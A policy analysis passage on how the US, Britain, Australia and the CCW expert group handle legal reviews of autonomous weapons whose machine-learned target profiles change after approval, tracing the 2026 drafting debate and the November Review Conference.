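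The service that owns a weapon must submit it for senior review, and can ask a working group for advice on whether a review is necessary. Officials must document a decision that a weapon belongs to one of the exempt categories. The directive does not require them to document a decision that an update stays within an earlier approval, although a service that retrained its models every week would make that decision most often.

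Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision and select only objects, not people, as targets. An updated Phalanx used in this way would not need senior review, though the rules on testing and legal review would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review for urgent military need.

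Outsiders can't check how officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, when asked about the process, would not comment on any particular weapon.

### Whether a newer version is in force

The 2023 directive is due for replacement. In a March briefing, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest revision. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. By early December there was no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version remains the latest publicly available.

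CSIS describes the yearly reviews that are to follow as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. These reviews cover the policy and do not require anyone to re-examine a weapon whose model has changed during the year.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the policy's existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require records of target selection data and logic, and require reports of failures and near misses to be collected centrally. Such records could show that a weapon's behaviour had moved outside its approval. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

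The Pentagon is trying to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. A memorandum of 28 September 2026 says that legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum also tells officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. A developer who retrained a model every week would still produce a new version before a 10-day review of the last one ended.

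According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the same memorandum forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule makes sense when two services want to buy the same gun, but officials may not know whether a change to a learned model has created a new risk until someone tests the changed model. They could avoid this problem by treating each set of parameters as a separate configuration.

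### Britain, Australia and the purchase of updates

Other states have published less about how they treat software changes. In Britain, which is a party to the protocol, a 2016 account of legal reviews from the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre supports the view that a legally significant modification makes a weapon new. This test is broader than the American rule on senior review because it isn't limited to listed changes, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. Britain has also convened a forum where states compare their methods.

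Australia, another party, described its process to the Geneva group in 2018. Israel has also shared information there, although the protocol does not bind it. Such exchanges could help states agree on when retraining requires a new review. But outsiders can learn little from them about actual decisions without knowing which versions were examined and what the reviewers found.

Whether a changed profile gets a new legal review depends largely on how a state buys its software. Legal reviews take place during procurement, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notice for a Geneva event (SIPRI, 2026). That works for a new missile, because a ministry has to decide to buy it. But a retrained model may arrive as an upgrade under an existing contract, with no new purchase to prompt a review.

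States are moving towards this kind of repeated buying, according to *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a SIPRI report based on documents, interviews and a workshop. Traditional procurement can take decades. The F-35 fighter, for example, went from first concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. With AI, the stages of specifying, testing and accepting often overlap and repeat. Goussac and Boulanin argue that this can make responsibilities clearer if someone is accountable at each decision point, but they found it hard to establish how states carry out their commitments on responsible AI.

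They recommend that states turn those commitments into testable requirements before inviting bids, and publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures. They also want states to remain able to check suppliers' claims themselves. For a target profile, a contract could require the supplier to deliver each new version with its match rates for named groups, the test images on which its results differ from the previous version's, and a description of the conditions tested. If the state has no contractual right to this information, its lawyers may be unable to tell whether the weapon they approved has become a new one.

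## What states have agreed about weapons that change their own targeting

A national review binds only the state that conducts it. The United States, Russia, China and other military powers have tried to agree on common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Its group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons meets in Geneva and decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on a "set of elements", a list of points that a future agreement might contain. One element limits how far a weapon may change itself. Another calls for a legal review when a modification affects how a weapon finds and strikes its targets.

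### From "significantly" to "material"

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), contains two relevant clauses. Under the first, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters without "human intervention", including through real-time machine learning. Under the second, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

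By the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, "substantial" had replaced "significant" in both clauses. More importantly, the first clause no longer referred to human intervention, and instead ruled out a substantial modification unless a human executed or authorised it. These details come from automatic, unofficial transcripts of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

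The paragraph numbers shifted almost daily as the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised the text.

| Date | Change by the weapon itself | Review of modifications | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | III.7.C | IV.2 | "significantly", "significant impact" |
| 1–2 September 2026 | 38(c) | 39(b) | "substantially", "substantial impact" |
| 3 September 2026 | 37(d) | 38 | "material" |
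| 4 September 2026, before adoption | 36(d) | 37 | Not quoted in the debate |

New Zealand raised the main objection to the word "substantial" on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate pointed out that nobody had defined the threshold and that a state might have to review a modification to find out whether its impact was substantial. New Zealand preferred to cover any modification that "may affect" targeting, but could also accept "material". Belgium and Ireland were open to "material". The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep "substantial" so that minor amendments would not automatically lead to a review.

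That afternoon the United Kingdom supported the word "material". According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that people who conduct legal reviews are more familiar with a standard of materiality. Mozambique also thought the word was clearer.

The Chair's draft of 3 September used "material" throughout, because the Chair considered words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. The delegates had been discussing the review clause, but the Chair also changed the clause on self-modification.

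The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye had stated for the record how it understood paragraph 36(d), so the clause on self-modification was still in the text then. Neither Türkiye's statement nor the Chair's later presentation of the report quotes the clause, so they don't show whether its wording changed again after 3 September.

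### Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability

States also disagreed about how well people must understand a weapon. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that users understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The draft did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability, but the Chair had put all four terms back by September.

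In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Pakistan made the fullest case for the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It argued that a person can judge an attack by its anticipated effects only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that this judgement means little unless the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it behaves consistently. Investigators, it said, need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards what happened and who was responsible. The ICRC supported Pakistan and called the four terms "bridging concepts" between the law and the weapon. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted to keep them, arguing that users cannot have meaningful control over a weapon without understanding how it works.

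Russia objected that it did not know what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, and found them hard to accept without definitions. China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" out of respect for national jurisdiction. Israel argued that requiring predictable effects might suggest more certainty than the law of armed conflict demands, but it would accept weapons that operate in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner". The United States rejected any abstract duty to understand a weapon, but offered to include testing of the weapon's reliability.

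Three other states, Türkiye, France and Singapore, wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately". Türkiye said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and France said that full explainability may be neither possible nor necessary.

The United Kingdom wanted to keep "explainable" and drop "traceable". It understood traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, and considered this closely related to explainability. The difference is clearer when a profile changes, because an explanation of why a model matched a bus is of little use if investigators do not know which version was running. As a practical substitute, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested recommending that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how the weapon functioned.

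The draft of 3 September kept the disputed paragraph and added an explanation of what the terms required. It is less clear whether the four terms were kept on the last day. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, the Chair said the adopted report required that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", but mentioned none of the four terms in that summary. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. These remarks are consistent with the removal of the four terms, but do not prove it.

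Other removals are easier to establish. On 3 September the Chair dropped a paragraph under which states would not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the Chair feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken existing obligations.

An earlier deletion matters more for profiles that change after approval. The December draft included the number of engagements among the limits that states should set, but the Chair's September text left this limit out. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Such a limit caps the damage however the profile changes, because a weapon that may strike only twice before someone reauthorises it can destroy at most a few vehicles.

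The ICRC also asked the group to restore a restriction limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. This would prevent a state from approving lorries as a target class, but it would not prevent a model from mistaking a lorry for a tank.

### Whether mission parameters include the target profile

The clause on self-modification applies to "mission parameters", which the GGE on LAWS did not define in the December draft. If the phrase does not cover the target profile, a weapon could change what it strikes without breaching the clause.

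Other parts of the draft support that narrow reading. The draft uses a different phrase, "parameters of the target(s)", when it describes what counts as an autonomous weapon. The review clause names target identification, selection and engagement, and the drafters could have used those words again if they had wanted to limit changes to recognition. On this reading, mission parameters are the limits on an operation, such as the types of targets, the duration and the area. A weapon sent to strike armour in a valley for two hours could stay within all of these limits while its model classified more and more vehicles as armour.

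The reference to real-time machine learning is the strongest argument for a broader reading. Learning during a mission is much more likely to change what a weapon recognises than where or how long it may operate, so the reference would have little purpose if the clause did not cover recognition. The limits that states should set also include types of targets. If a weapon sent against armour begins to identify civilian trucks as targets, the types of targets it strikes have changed in practice, even though the order still specifies armour.

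Pakistan's delegate indirectly supported this view on 1 September. The delegate argued that control always comes from people, and listed the target profile, along with the area and duration, among the things people set for a weapon. But the remark was about a neighbouring paragraph, and no other delegation took it up as a definition.

The September clause may also no longer refer to machine learning. The Emirati delegate went through the clause in some detail without mentioning machine learning, and Israel, Belgium and China did not mention it either when they discussed the clause. Without that reference, the broader reading would lose its best support in the text.

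Before the group adopted the report, the Chair recorded how it had understood the definition of an autonomous weapon. If personnel have picked out a particular formation, they have determined a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon a category and the weapon determines which objects in that category to strike, the definition covers it. The elements therefore apply to weapons that work from a target profile, but the Chair's explanation doesn't make the profile a mission parameter.

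The broader reading fits the clause's purpose better, because the people who launch a weapon can't anticipate its effects if it may redefine its targets. Drafters could remove the ambiguity by adding "including the target profile" after "mission parameters".

### Who has to authorise a change, and when

The phrase "human intervention" in the December draft could cover a person approving a new profile, but also a person pressing a button to let the weapon continue without knowing that the profile has changed. The September wording is better because someone has to make or authorise the modification. It still does not specify who that person is, when they must decide or what they must know.

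Belgium's delegate warned that the September wording would allow an employee of a weapon's manufacturer to approve a substantial change proposed by the weapon. Belgium wanted the clause to refer to a human operating the system. The Chair described the changes in the next draft as mainly stylistic, which suggests that Belgium's addition was not included.

Belgium's proposal would put the decision closer to the attack, but an operator may know less than the employee about what the change does. Suppose the operator must approve lowering the threshold of the drifting weapon in the earlier example from 7 to 6.5. An engineer might know from tests which civilian vehicles produce readings between those values, while the operator knows whether such vehicles are on the road below. Each needs the other's information to decide well, and the operator may have only seconds.

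Israel opposed the requirement for human authorisation. It wanted the clause to prohibit only modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL", arguing that lawful updates may take place within legal and technical limits set in advance, without a person's involvement at the time. This reasoning fits a correction for fog that testers have already checked, but Israel's wording does not require anyone to set or test such limits beforehand. A weapon could change its own profile freely as long as the result was lawful, and people might discover that a change was unlawful only after the weapon had struck a civilian target such as a bus.

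China feared that the clause would lead to constant human control and would rule out reliable advance authorisation. The United States found it problematic practically and legally, and proposed instead that people be able to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible. This ability would help if an operator saw the weapon approaching a bus, but an operator who did not know the profile had changed would have less reason to watch for such an error.

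Singapore warned about a related proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said that in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a strong objection to making people supervise every shot, but a much weaker one to making them authorise changes to the target profile, because an air-defence weapon can use a frozen profile during those seconds and receive an update later.

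The ICRC and the United Kingdom accept that people can control a weapon without steering it directly. The ICRC holds that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The United Kingdom argued that people make the legal judgements and then put them into effect through measures applied to the weapon and its use. A fixed lower limit on a threshold could be such a measure, since it still applies when nobody can reach the weapon.

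In its statement of 4 September, Türkiye said it understands that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, performed within mission parameters that a human has authorised in advance. These two examples raise little difficulty, because a weapon that dodges a missile or flies around a hill has not changed what it may strike.

The same reading could permit much more if the functions include learning. If a commander authorises strikes on "armour" and the model then learns a wider definition, someone could argue that the weapon has stayed within the authorised parameter. This resembles the circular case in weapons reviews, where approval of a weapon's ability to change is taken to cover every later profile.

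Advance authorisation works as a check only if it limits what the weapon may later match. The word "armour" alone does not set that limit, so the authorisation also needs a rule such as one that a drifting threshold can never go below 6.5.

Pakistan identified a similar weakness in the neighbouring paragraph on human judgement. The 1 September draft allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the weapon's use will comply with the law. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making this determination in good faith before launch, even if it could not limit what the weapon did next. Norway added that a determination before activation is not always enough, because the law requires people to reassess when circumstances change.

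### When a change is material

"Material" may be more familiar to lawyers than "substantial", but the group's debate did not produce a way to measure it. New Zealand's objection still applies, since testers have to measure what a new version does before anyone can tell whether the change is material. This is harder when the weapon changes itself in flight, because it would have to request authorisation before making a material change. Its software would therefore need a numerical limit, which people would have to choose before launch.

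The limit would also need a fixed starting point. In the ten-truck example, each truck lowered the threshold by 0.125 or less, but together they lowered it by more than 0.8. As with weekly updates, the software would have to compare each step with the profile that people last approved, not only with the step before.

The United States proposed a more precise test for updates, under which states should review a modification if it could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". The test depends on the legal effect of a change, not its technical size. If an update raises a profile's false-match rate from 0.5% to 2%, a commander may no longer be able to use the weapon lawfully near a busy road, though the increase would make no difference in a desert without civilians. Under the proposal, the update would need a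 review if the earlier approval had covered roads. But the test keeps the word "substantially", and someone would still have to measure the false-match rate.

New Zealand's "may affect" is the most cautious of the proposed wordings. It would cover almost every retrained model, because retraining can change the score of any object, and a force that updated its software weekly would need about 52 reviews a year. Approving a limited range of changes in advance would make that workable, but none of the wordings provides for it.

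Russia wanted to delete the review clause because it thought the ordinary legal review already covered the matter. Switzerland disagreed because the main paragraph on reviews does not explicitly mention modifications, and Ukraine also wanted to distinguish new weapons from modified ones. The clause is useful because, without it, a state could treat each retrained model as the same weapon and never review it again.

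### Whether the clauses bind anyone

The clause on self-modification creates no legal duty; in December it was one of several measures that states "should" take. In September Israel saw these measures as practical tools that a state might use where appropriate. The United States did not include the clause among the three measures it considered always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The ICRC insisted that all the listed measures were necessary for autonomous weapons. Norway praised the Chair's opening words for presenting the measures as neither mandatory nor optional, and thought this could bridge the differences. Under such wording, however, a state can ignore the clause without breaking any rule, although an attack with the changed profile might still be unlawful under the ordinary rules on distinction,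 proportionality and precautions.

The review clause has a firmer basis. The September drafts placed it under the word "must", qualified by a reference to each state's existing obligations. Parties to Additional Protocol I already have a duty to review new weapons, and the clause supports the view that this duty covers modified weapons too. Türkiye, which is not a party, joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" applies to each state only to the extent of its own obligations, and that the elements neither create new duties nor reflect settled customary law.

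In a March statement, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the December section on reviews and testing, so that the section could become the basis for legal rules. Türkiye maintained that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding agreement.

The adopted report gives later negotiators an agreed starting point. It recommends that the parties endorse the elements, without prejudging the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

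### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties took up that decision at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) said that the organization, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

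About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia had said at the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Israel had told the group of experts that existing law was sufficient.

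The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The group of experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. It again asked them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, and cited a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.
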